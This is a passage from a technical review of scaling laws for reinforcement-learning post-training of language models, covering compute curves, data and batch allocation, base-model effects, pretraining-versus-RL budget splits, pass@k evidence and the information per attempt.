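Along any one of these curves, halving the remaining gap to the ceiling takes only about 1.4 to 1.5 times the compute, but the gap soon becomes too small to be worth closing. To keep improving, a developer has to move to a curve with a higher ceiling. The larger batch and the longer responses each raised the ceiling, but each also more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. Two examples are too few to establish how fast the compute needed would grow with further increases in batch size or response length.

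Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and attempts and how to scale the advantages, mainly changed the speed of approach. PipelineRL overlaps generation with training and sends new parameters to the generating chips even when they are mid-response. It got close to the ceiling much sooner than an older method that alternates between the two jobs, partly because the chips spent less time waiting. The division between ceiling and speed isn't strict, however. Khatri and colleagues list PipelineRL among the efficiency choices in their summary but credit it with a slightly higher ceiling in their detailed results.

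### Prompts that give no signal

A group of attempts that all succeed or all fail teaches the model nothing under GRPO. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all get the same result is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, that chance is negligible if the model solves the problem half the time, 19% if it solves it 90% of the time, and 85% if it solves it either 99% or 1% of the time. As a model improves, it therefore wastes more attempts on problems it has already mastered.

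Khatri and colleagues used two filters. Zero-variance filtering removes a prompt from the update when all its attempts have the same reward. This doesn't save any generation, because the model has already produced those attempts, but it stops such prompts from diluting the batch average. (DAPO's original recipe also draws new prompts until the batch is full again.) The second filter tracks pass rates and permanently removes any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time, which does save later attempts. Each filter raised the fitted ceiling when tested separately.

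### Removing one component at a time

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every variant's ceiling was within the 2-point margin, even when the reversed choice was FP32 or CISPO, which had both made a large difference earlier.

The effect of a component depends on the rest of the recipe. FP32 helps most with losses like DAPO's, which are sensitive to small mismatches in probability. With CISPO, it made little difference to the 8B model but did help on Scout. A developer therefore can't predict how much a combined recipe will improve by adding up the gains from separate experiments.

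The variants still differed in speed. To compare their speeds, Khatri and colleagues set A to the average across the variants and refitted the curves. B was 2.01 for the full recipe and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. At those values, reaching 90% of the available gain takes 8.9 times as much compute as reaching 10% with the full recipe, and 12 times as much with the DAPO loss.

Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article on the study, argues that such curves are most useful for comparing design choices and reveal less about the nature of models than pretraining laws do. Accuracy on a set of RL problems has a maximum and is a much narrower measure than predicting text in general. The study's experiments that removed single components fit this view, since they ranked recipes for one model on one dataset. The article also notes that the study provides no evidence on other kinds of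 data or on how to choose a base model.

### Why an early lead can disappear

A recipe with a low ceiling and an early midpoint will be ahead in a short test. The standard run and the run with longer responses show how misleading this can be. If we assume that both start at 30%, their fitted parameters give these scores:

| GPU-hours | Standard responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 36% |
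| 10,000 | 59% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run is 18 points ahead. The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, after which the run with longer responses stays ahead. A developer choosing by early scores would pick the standard recipe, which can't get past 61%. But that would be the right choice with a budget of 20,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues advise raising the ceiling first and improving speed afterwards, which makes sense only for a developer with enough compute to train past the crossing point.

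### Attempts, problems and update steps

Even with a fixed recipe, a developer has to decide how to divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026; not the Cheng group in the previous section) studied this in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measure compute as the total number of rollouts, Bₚ × n × M, where Bₚ is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of update steps.

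They sorted mathematics problems by how often one of the models solved them before training. The easy set had about 6,000 problems that the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had about 5,000 that it solved at most one time in 16. They then varied n from 8 to 2,048.

With 32 problems per batch, runs with few attempts per problem improved fastest at first but levelled off early, and runs with more attempts overtook them. The best number of attempts per problem therefore rose with the training budget. On the easy problems it stopped rising at 512, and 2,048 attempts gave no further improvement. On the hard problems it stopped rising at a lower number, and 512 attempts led to a worse final score.

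Hard problems call for fewer attempts, even though each extra attempt raises the chance of a success. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, while 512 attempts will almost always include a success. But many problems in the hard set stayed unsolved however many attempts the model made. The researchers' explanation is that making fewer attempts leaves compute for more updates on the problems where the model has begun to succeed.

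On easy problems, more attempts mostly made the model more reliable, increasing the share of problems it solved in all four of four attempts. On hard problems, they mostly increased the share it solved at least once in four attempts.

An update that helps with one problem can hurt another. Some of the easy problems ended training with a pass rate near zero, although the model had solved them at least 30% of the time at the start. Progress was more even with more attempts per problem. If problems had no effect on one another, theory would favour more update steps instead.

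The number of problems per batch (Bₚ) mattered less on the easy set, where changing it moved the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts per problem (n). On the hard set, the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%, so neither was clearly more important. When hardware fixed the total batch size, the best split on easy problems shifted from more problems to more attempts per problem as the number of update steps grew. On hard problems, the best split changed irregularly.

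Khatri and colleagues found that changing n between 8 and 32 had little effect, with ceilings between 58.5% and 61%. The two results are compatible because this study tested a much narrower range of n and kept the total batch size fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues offer a rule for the direction of change, but their numbers don't transfer. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts, n, peaked at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. For the other two models, scores on easy problems stopped improving or fell at 128 attempts. A developer would have to find the turning point again for each new model or problem set, which would use up some of the compute the rule is supposed to save.

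### Generating, updating and scoring

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute budget into generating attempts, updating the model, and scoring. Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program checks the answers, but a process reward model, a second network that grades the intermediate steps, can use a noticeable share of the budget.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on Polaris-53K with a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest frozen. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs spent about 72% of the compute on updates with rule-based rewards and about 44% to 45% with process rewards. The grading network for process rewards used part of the same budget, leaving less for everything else, so the lower share doesn't mean that process rewards require less learning.

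The best division also depended on the measure of success. Runs with process rewards scored highest on the training reward when they used fewer updates, but runs with many updates usually got the most correct final answers on two standard mathematics tests. A division in between scored highest when a separate model graded the quality of the reasoning.

The differences in final-answer accuracy are too small to support strong conclusions. The best scores for the five kinds of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 problems, and the sampling error on such a score is about 2 points. The experiments also used only two attempts per problem. With a right-or-wrong reward, on average at most half of such pairs contain one success and one failure, and the rest give no signal. More attempts would change how much compute goes to generation and might also change the best way to divide compute. Wilhelm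 and Kao do not claim a general law, and the settings they chose using small pilot runs did not beat their baseline on held-out tests. Their results mainly show that two runs with the same total FLOP can use that compute for very different things.

### A ceiling that the early curve can't reveal

All of Khatri and colleagues' forecasts in the first table began after the bend in the curve. Before the bend, the ceiling is very hard to identify, and the formula shows why. When C is far below Cmid, the sigmoid is approximately

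R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) · (C/Cmid)^B

The early data can determine B and the ratio (A − R₀)/Cmid^B, but not A and Cmid separately, because a higher ceiling A with a later midpoint Cmid gives almost the same early curve.

Suppose B is 1. One run has 30 points of available gain and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and another has 60 points and a midpoint of 20,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first has gained 5.0 points and the second 5.5, a difference well within the 2-point margin. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the first has gained 27 points and the second 50.

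When researchers have smaller budgets, their RL runs can end too early to estimate the ceiling. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most runs covered only the early part of the curve, and the researchers could fit the sigmoid reliably only for models with 20 million parameters. For the other sizes, they measured the local slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope is enough to compare models over the range tested, but it doesn't give a ceiling.

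The fits by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who compared straight lines with sigmoids, show the same weakness. For their run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on the MATH500 test was 100%, the highest value they allowed, and the fitted midpoint lay near the end of the data. For the run that mixed mathematics and coding, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, and the model had reached 36.7%, so it had about 12 points left to gain by the first fit and about 1 point by the second. The researchers warn against reading these values as long-run limits.

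Developers therefore tend to get a reliable estimate of the ceiling after the run has already made most of its gain. The estimate can still save money, because a developer who sees that the curve has flattened at 8,000 GPU-hours knows not to spend another 90,000 on the same recipe. But developers can't use it to judge in advance whether a new model or a new kind of task will be worth a large run.

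### Tests from other sources

Khatri and colleagues scored their models on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. This is the natural way to test a scaling curve, and pretraining researchers do the same. But developers care about tasks the training set doesn't cover.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues instead used separate benchmarks for their forecasts to nearly twice the compute. The predictions were close to the later scores on mathematics benchmarks but less reliable on coding and planning benchmarks. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual scores, so a forecast can be accurate for the average but poor for individual benchmarks.

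In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks, while their scores on held-out training problems kept rising. A developer watching only the held-out score would have kept training for gains that didn't carry over to those benchmarks. Larger batches avoided this. Khatri and colleagues add that longer responses and larger models also seemed to help on outside benchmarks, and that the two kinds of score tended to rise together.

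Coding scores can also follow a predictable curve but rise much more slowly than mathematics scores. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding together and fitted a separate curve to each, and both curves extrapolated well. The steepness parameter B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for coding, so going from 10% to 90% of the available gain would take about 8.5 times the compute in mathematics and 56 times in coding. A forecast based only on the mathematics results would greatly overestimate how sharply coding scores rise.

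### Tasks with many steps

Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again, to future work. In these tasks, researchers must also choose how many turns the model may take before an attempt counts as a failure. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied this limit in *Elastic Horizon*, using two sets of tasks in which models operate apps or call software tools. As the limit increased, success rose at first and then levelled off, while the compute used for training kept growing in proportion to the length of the attempts.

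The useful limit depends on the model's skill, so it changes during training. Zhang and colleagues track it using the lengths of recent successful attempts. They take the length that 90% of those attempts stay within, add a small allowance for harder tasks, and move the current limit part of the way towards the result. Runs that started with limits of 10 and 50 turns both settled on the plateau. The method gave the best success rates for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and used up to 25% fewer tokens per step. These results are compatible with ScaleRL, where longer responses raised the ceiling, because a longer limit can help only if the model has a use for it, and extra turns in these tasks often went to repeated or unproductive actions.

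Some evidence on prediction now exists for agents too. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite a Meta report that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. But training scores alone can't show whether the model improved on new tasks.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a law for dividing compute among model size and several kinds of training data, using models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base amount. It then predicted the best division for a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, at 32 times the base amount, which is four times the largest budget in the fit.

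The predicted division scored 4.0 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the alternatives. One alternative, adapted from the Chinchilla rule for pretraining, would have needed about 1.4 times the compute to match it. The exponents changed by less than 0.04 when the researchers refitted them on software-engineering and web tasks. This extrapolation is more demanding than predicting the effect of doubling compute within one run. It shows that researchers can use small experiments to find a better way to divide a larger budget for agent training, although the test covers only one combination of budget and model size. It doesn't establish where a long agentic run will stop improving.

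## How the base model sets the returns to RL

The forecasts in the previous section all hold the starting model fixed, but the curve also depends on the model. Under the same recipe, the fitted ceiling was 10 points higher for Scout than for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who wants a higher score can therefore spend more on RL, or spend the same money on a better base model and run RL on that. To compare the two options, we need to know how model size and pretraining change the curve.

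### Larger models improve faster

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeated each run three times, and measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems. For each size, the error followed a power law in RL compute:

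ln(error) = −K(N) · ln C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, C is the RL compute in FLOP, and E(N) is a constant that sets the overall level for each size. K(N), the learning efficiency, determines how fast the error falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−K). K rises with model size, but it levels off:

K(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

Kmax is the limit K approaches as model size increases, and N₀ is the size at which K reaches half of Kmax. For the versions without instruction tuning, the fit gave a Kmax of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion parameters. In the table below, the pass rates are measured, and the other columns are calculated from these two constants.

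| Model size | Pass rate after RL | K | Fall in error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 14% | 0.025 | 6% | about 900 billion times |
| 7B | 29% | 0.047 | 10% | about 2.5 million times |
| 14B | 39% | 0.070 | 15% | about 21,000 times |
| 32B | 51% | 0.096 | 20% | about 1,400 times |
| 72B | 56% | 0.114 | 23% | about 430 times |
| Infinitely large | – | 0.135 | 27% | about 170 times |

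Halving the error requires multiplying compute by a factor that is about 2 billion times smaller for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the 3-billion-parameter one. Gains in percentage points differ less between models. If the law continued to hold, ten times the compute would take the 72-billion-parameter model from 56% to about 67%, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 29% to about 36%.

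Increasing model size also has diminishing returns. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises K by 48%, but going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 19%. By this formula, no model could have a K more than 18% above that of the 72-billion-parameter model.

The formula predicts K for a larger model more reliably than it estimates the limit, Kmax. When Tan and colleagues fitted it only to models of up to 32 billion parameters, it gave a K of 0.122 for the 72-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.114 from the fit that included that model. But Kmax differed between the two fits (0.135 and 0.152), and they had no larger models to test which value was closer. The formula also leaves out some variation among small models. In the first version of the paper (2025), which stopped at 14 billion parameters, they fitted a slope separately for each size, and the slope for the 1.5-billion-parameter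 model was twice that for the 3-billion-parameter one.

For the same RL compute, the larger model nearly always had the lower error. The exception was between the two largest models, where the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion-parameter one early in training. Each update takes less than half as much compute on the smaller model, so it gets more than twice as many updates for the same compute. All these comparisons leave out the compute used for pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a finished model but not for a company that has to train its own.

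Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, and they conclude that the law doesn't depend on the architecture, but the constants were quite different. At about 70 billion parameters, halving the error would take about 830 times the compute for the instruction-tuned Qwen model and about 8,500 times for the Llama model. Two models of the same size can therefore get very different returns from RL.

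The researchers also fitted the law using the number of training problems instead of compute, and the constants were nearly the same (a Kmax of 0.135 and an N₀ of 11.5 billion). For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of problems it works through, whether new or repeated, so the two fits describe the same curve and the second isn't independent evidence.

A pure power law has no ceiling, since it implies that enough RL would remove every error. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer an alternative that divides the error into a floor, which is lower for larger models, and a part that RL can remove. The removable part shrinks along an S-curve as training continues. They estimated it from the first 30% of each run:

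| Model size | Error that RL can remove |
|---|---|
| 3B | 7 points |
| 7B | 19 points |
| 14B | 25 points |
| 32B | 33 points |
| 72B | 31 points |

The gain available from RL stops growing with model size at 32 billion parameters, perhaps because a larger model makes fewer errors to begin with. Ceilings estimated from early data may be unreliable, but these runs had already passed their fitted midpoints by the 30% mark. Both formulas fit the data well and predict that small models gain little from RL, but they differ on whether developers can keep improving the largest models through RL.

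### Varying the pretraining itself

Released models of different sizes also differ in training data and training time, and outsiders can't rerun the training to separate the effects. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* avoids this problem by using chess, where even very small models can learn something useful and it was practical to pretrain them many times.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens at four tokens per move. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, which is a form of step-by-step reasoning without any words. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles that each have one correct line of play. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran RL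 on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, which they described with a single law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and C is RL compute. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the loss at the end of pretraining, which measures how badly the model predicts human moves. The researchers set Cref, a reference amount of RL compute, at 10²⁰ FLOP.

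The first term, f(L), is the score at the reference compute, and it depends only on the pretraining loss L. The fitted function is f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L), so reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from about 14% to 24%. According to a separate fit of the pretraining runs, the loss can't go below 0.412, because human moves are partly unpredictable. At that loss, f is about 68%, so better pretraining alone can't raise the predicted score at the reference compute above that level.

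The second term, g(N, T), is the number of points the model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers fitted it as a linear function of log₁₀ T and log₁₀ N, where T is the number of pretraining tokens and N is the model size. The coefficient on log₁₀ T is about 0.017, so a model pretrained on ten times as much text gains about 1.7 more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size had a weaker effect, with a coefficient between 0.004 and 0.014 depending on which sizes the researchers left out of the fit.

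Better pretraining thus raises the score at a given amount of RL and increases what further RL adds. These two effects may have the same cause. On a sigmoid, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is proportional to the distance between the starting score and the ceiling. The researchers could estimate the ceiling for ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model, and it ranged from 12% to 47%. All ten runs used the same model size and RL recipe, so the difference came from pretraining. A curve that rises to 47% has to gain more percentage points per tenfold increase in compute than one that stops at 12%, even if both have the same efficiency exponent.

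Scores tracked pretraining loss more closely as RL continued. The size of their rank correlation, which would be 1 if lower loss always went with a higher score, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. An exponential curve in the loss explained 70% of the variation in scores before RL and 98% at the reference compute. RL seems to have brought out differences between the models that pretraining had already created.

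The 0.99 comes partly from extrapolation. By the researchers' formula for compute, 5,000 steps of RL on the 50-million-parameter model take less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, even if every attempt runs to the maximum length. The small models therefore never reached 10²⁰ FLOP, and their scores at that point come from extending a fitted line beyond the data.

To test the whole law, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they had to predict the loss as well. When they instead left out all the runs of one model size at a time, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one larger than every model used in the fit.

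The law predicts the level of a run's scores better than it predicts how they will change during the run. With predicted losses, it was less accurate than a flat line at the run's own average on more than half of the runs. Scores in many of those runs barely changed during RL, so even a small error in the predicted level made the law less accurate than the flat line. But a developer deciding whether to continue a run cares mostly about how the scores will change.

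### A check on mathematics

The researchers then pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, fine-tuned each in the same way, and ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Results on 500 held-out problems showed the same pattern as in chess. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, the relationship tightened with more RL compute, and the gain from each tenfold increase in compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

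This makes it less likely that the chess result depends on the game's small vocabulary and exact rules. But all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run of one model, so the experiment can't show the effect of model size or the best way to divide a budget. In addition, most of the pretraining text was about mathematics, and a general corpus might lower the loss without helping RL on mathematics as much.

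### Dividing one budget between pretraining and RL

With a fixed compute budget, stopping pretraining early leaves more compute for RL but gives it a weaker starting model. The chess researchers compared different splits for each model size and identified the best-scoring one at every total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

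They also used the fitted law to search many more combinations than they could train, covering 13 model sizes, 260 total budgets, and about 400 ways of dividing each budget. In this search, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model did. The best amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the Chinchilla method recommends for the compute left for pretraining.

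To interpret these shares, let g be the points gained from ten times the RL compute and h the points gained from ten times the pretraining compute. An extra FLOP of RL adds points in proportion to g divided by the RL compute so far, and an extra FLOP of pretraining adds points in proportion to h divided by the pretraining compute so far. The two gains are equal at the best split, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would add points. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is then g to h.

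An RL share of 5% therefore implies that ten times the pretraining is worth about 19 times as many points as ten times the RL. At a 20% share, it is worth 4 times as many, and at 32%, about twice as many. RL's share rises because each further increase in pretraining reduces the loss by less, while the gain from RL holds steady or grows.

The calculation also shows how much a developer loses by scaling RL alone. If a developer starts at the best division, with 28% of its compute in RL, and then puts all of a tenfold increase in total compute into RL, it gets only about 43% of the improvement it would get by keeping the same shares, assuming g and h stay the same. Even with the best division, each equal gain in score requires multiplying total compute by a constant factor, and that factor is larger with a poor division.

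The researchers measured compute in FLOP, not dollars, and RL usually costs more per FLOP because chips sit idle during generation. This doesn't change the best division of money as long as g and h are roughly constant. If the price of an RL FLOP doubles, the same spending buys half as many, which makes each one worth twice as much at the margin. The developer should then spend the same share of its money on RL and accept less RL compute.

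The exact percentages matter less than the trend, because a range of shares gives almost the same predicted score as the best one, and that range moves upwards as the budget grows. The researchers also intended to adjust the models for longer inputs during fine-tuning, but the adjustment did not take effect, which held back the smaller models most. These shares maximise scores on chess puzzles for models of up to 680 million parameters, and they don't show whether the companies training the largest models spend the right amount on RL.

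### Why the law can't be extended to the largest models

The joint law eventually predicts scores above 100%, as does any log-linear law for a score with a maximum. Suppose a model scores 60% at 10²⁰ FLOP and gains 10 points from each tenfold increase. The law then predicts 100% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 110% at 10²⁵. A developer working at that scale would also have pretrained on far more text, which makes g larger, so the predicted score would pass 100% sooner.

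The line also fails at small enough amounts of RL, where it falls below the model's score before RL. The researchers had to add a floor to their search to prevent this. They derived the line as an approximation to the sigmoid around one point, and warn that it is not evidence of unlimited improvement. On the easiest puzzles, the approximation had already broken down within their data. The strongest models, with 200 million and 680 million parameters, were so close to their ceilings that their measured slopes were low. A forecast for a larger model therefore needs a curve with a ceiling.

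### What pretraining compute predicts in released models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted such curves to thousands of post-trained models built by others. They used about 5,000 existing evaluation results and evaluated another 2,400 models themselves, covering releases from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score is a practical estimate of what a good developer can get out of a base model, and it doesn't rely on a few outliers.

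The estimates followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable score was 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

The researchers tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The improvement is modest, partly because most models fall below any high line, even a flat one.

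Mathematics was the main exception, because the attainable score kept rising over time for models with the same pretraining compute. A second fit, based on model size and release date, put the attainable mathematics score for 13-billion-parameter models at 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 15% to 52%. The 54% for mathematics at 10²⁴ FLOP pools models from different years, so it is much too low a target for a new model.

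Some base models already scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Post-training therefore has more to add in mathematics than in knowledge, which models mostly acquire during pretraining. Pretraining still matters in mathematics, even with better methods. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared newer models with older ones, they found most of the improvement among models with a lot of pretraining compute. This is consistent with the chess result, where better-pretrained models gained more from the same RL.

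Their data can't show how much of the improvement came from RL. They recorded the compute for pretraining but not for post-training, and developers changed their training data and fine-tuning over the same years. Some models may also have trained on problems very similar to those in the tests. The researchers checked for this by testing whether models released after AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scored higher on it than their results on an older test would predict. The difference was positive but not statistically significant, so they can't rule out a small effect.

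### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The best way to divide a budget also depends on what RL does to a model. If RL only makes the model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, the base model limits what RL can achieve. If RL can teach the model to solve new kinds of problems, a developer can keep improving the same base model for much longer.

Researchers usually test whether RL gives a model new abilities by measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. They use a large k because a base model that solves a problem once in hundreds of attempts already has some ability to solve it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts. The paper argues that RL mainly sharpens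 reasoning patterns that the base model already prefers. By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) reported that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve.

The chess experiments mostly support the first view. RL kept raising pass@1 in every run, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often improved pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. Even long training, in runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, didn't reliably widen the range of solved puzzles. But sixteen attempts is a small number for measuring that range, and a model could have improved on puzzles it solves once in a thousand attempts without visibly changing pass@16.

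In chess, the researchers could also calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 barely changed. After RL, the models considered more alternatives at each point but didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

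Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared models before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the model hadn't trained on and rarely solved before RL, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The base model had failed all 1,024 attempts on 66% of the problems, so the 17-point rise means that the model after RL solved at least 26% of those (17/66).

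Part of this gain could come simply from a base model learning to give its answer in the required format. But pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose for Gemma-3-12B, which was already instruction-tuned, even though its pass@1 fell. The training data also mattered. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, RL on mathematics alone and RL on mathematics plus coding moved Qwen's pass@1024 in opposite directions.

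The researchers then compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 attempts had used. In one programming question, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

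The theory from which Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived their two scaling laws can explain why RL sometimes raises pass@k at large k and sometimes lowers it, because shifting probability between existing strategies can make rare solutions more or less common. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@1024 falls to about 55%. If RL raises the success rate on every problem in another set from 0.01% to 1%, pass@1 is still only 1%, but pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

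Pass@k therefore can't show whether an ability is new, because a success rate of zero looks the same as one too small to show up in k attempts. For a developer, the distinction may not matter much. A solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts is of little use unless someone can run a million attempts and recognise the correct one. If RL makes that solution common, the developer gains something useful, whether or not the ability is new.

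Where the gains from RL stop affects when a developer should shift spending to pretraining. If Yue and colleagues are right about the developer's tasks, RL makes the model more reliable on problems the base model can already sometimes solve. RL is then worth funding while the base model's pass@k is far above its pass@1, but once that gap has closed, the money should go to pretraining. If the *ProRL* result applies instead, longer RL on the same base model could still let it solve new problems, and a developer that switches to pretraining when progress slows may be giving up too early.

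The evidence from Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggests that both can be true of the same model on different tasks, so a developer has to test its own model. It can do this before starting a large run by sampling the base model many times on a small set of target problems. Making 1,024 attempts at each of 100 problems takes about 6% as many attempts as their 200-step run, and no training updates. Problems that the model solves occasionally are good candidates for RL. If it never solves a problem, the case for a better base model is stronger, although the BoxNet result shows that RL can sometimes work there too.

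## How much a model can learn from each attempt

The base model's success rate on a task also limits how much it can learn from each attempt. A checking program returns only a pass or a fail after the model has generated thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. RL therefore provides less information per token, but this only weakly supports the inference some writers have drawn, that RL must be a very inefficient use of compute.

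### Bits per attempt

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, then finding out whether an attempt passed gives, on average,

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. The first term is the surprise of a pass, −log₂ p, weighted by how often passes happen, and the second does the same for failures. H(p) peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.08, because the result is nearly always the failure that one would expect.

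The thousands of tokens in the attempt don't raise this limit. John Schulman and colleagues prove this for GRPO and similar methods in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). These methods take the change that would make the attempt's tokens more probable and multiply it by the advantage. The model wrote those tokens itself, so that change contains nothing new about which answers are right. Only the advantage depends on the scorer, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does. A method that also trained the model to predict what it observes during a task could learn more from the same attempt.

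The table assumes each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. The last column gives −log₂ p, the information, in bits, from being shown a correct answer that the model had given probability p.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Tokens per bit | Chance that 16 attempts all fail | Bits from being shown the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | about 0.002% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 19% | 3.3 |
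| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 85% | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 | 98% | 10.0 |

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts provides at most 1.3 bits of information. The model learns nothing from the 85% of groups in which every attempt fails. Most of the other groups contain a single success, which gets an advantage of +3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. The model therefore learns from rare, large updates that make everything in the one successful attempt more likely, including the parts that had nothing to do with its success.

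### A factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000

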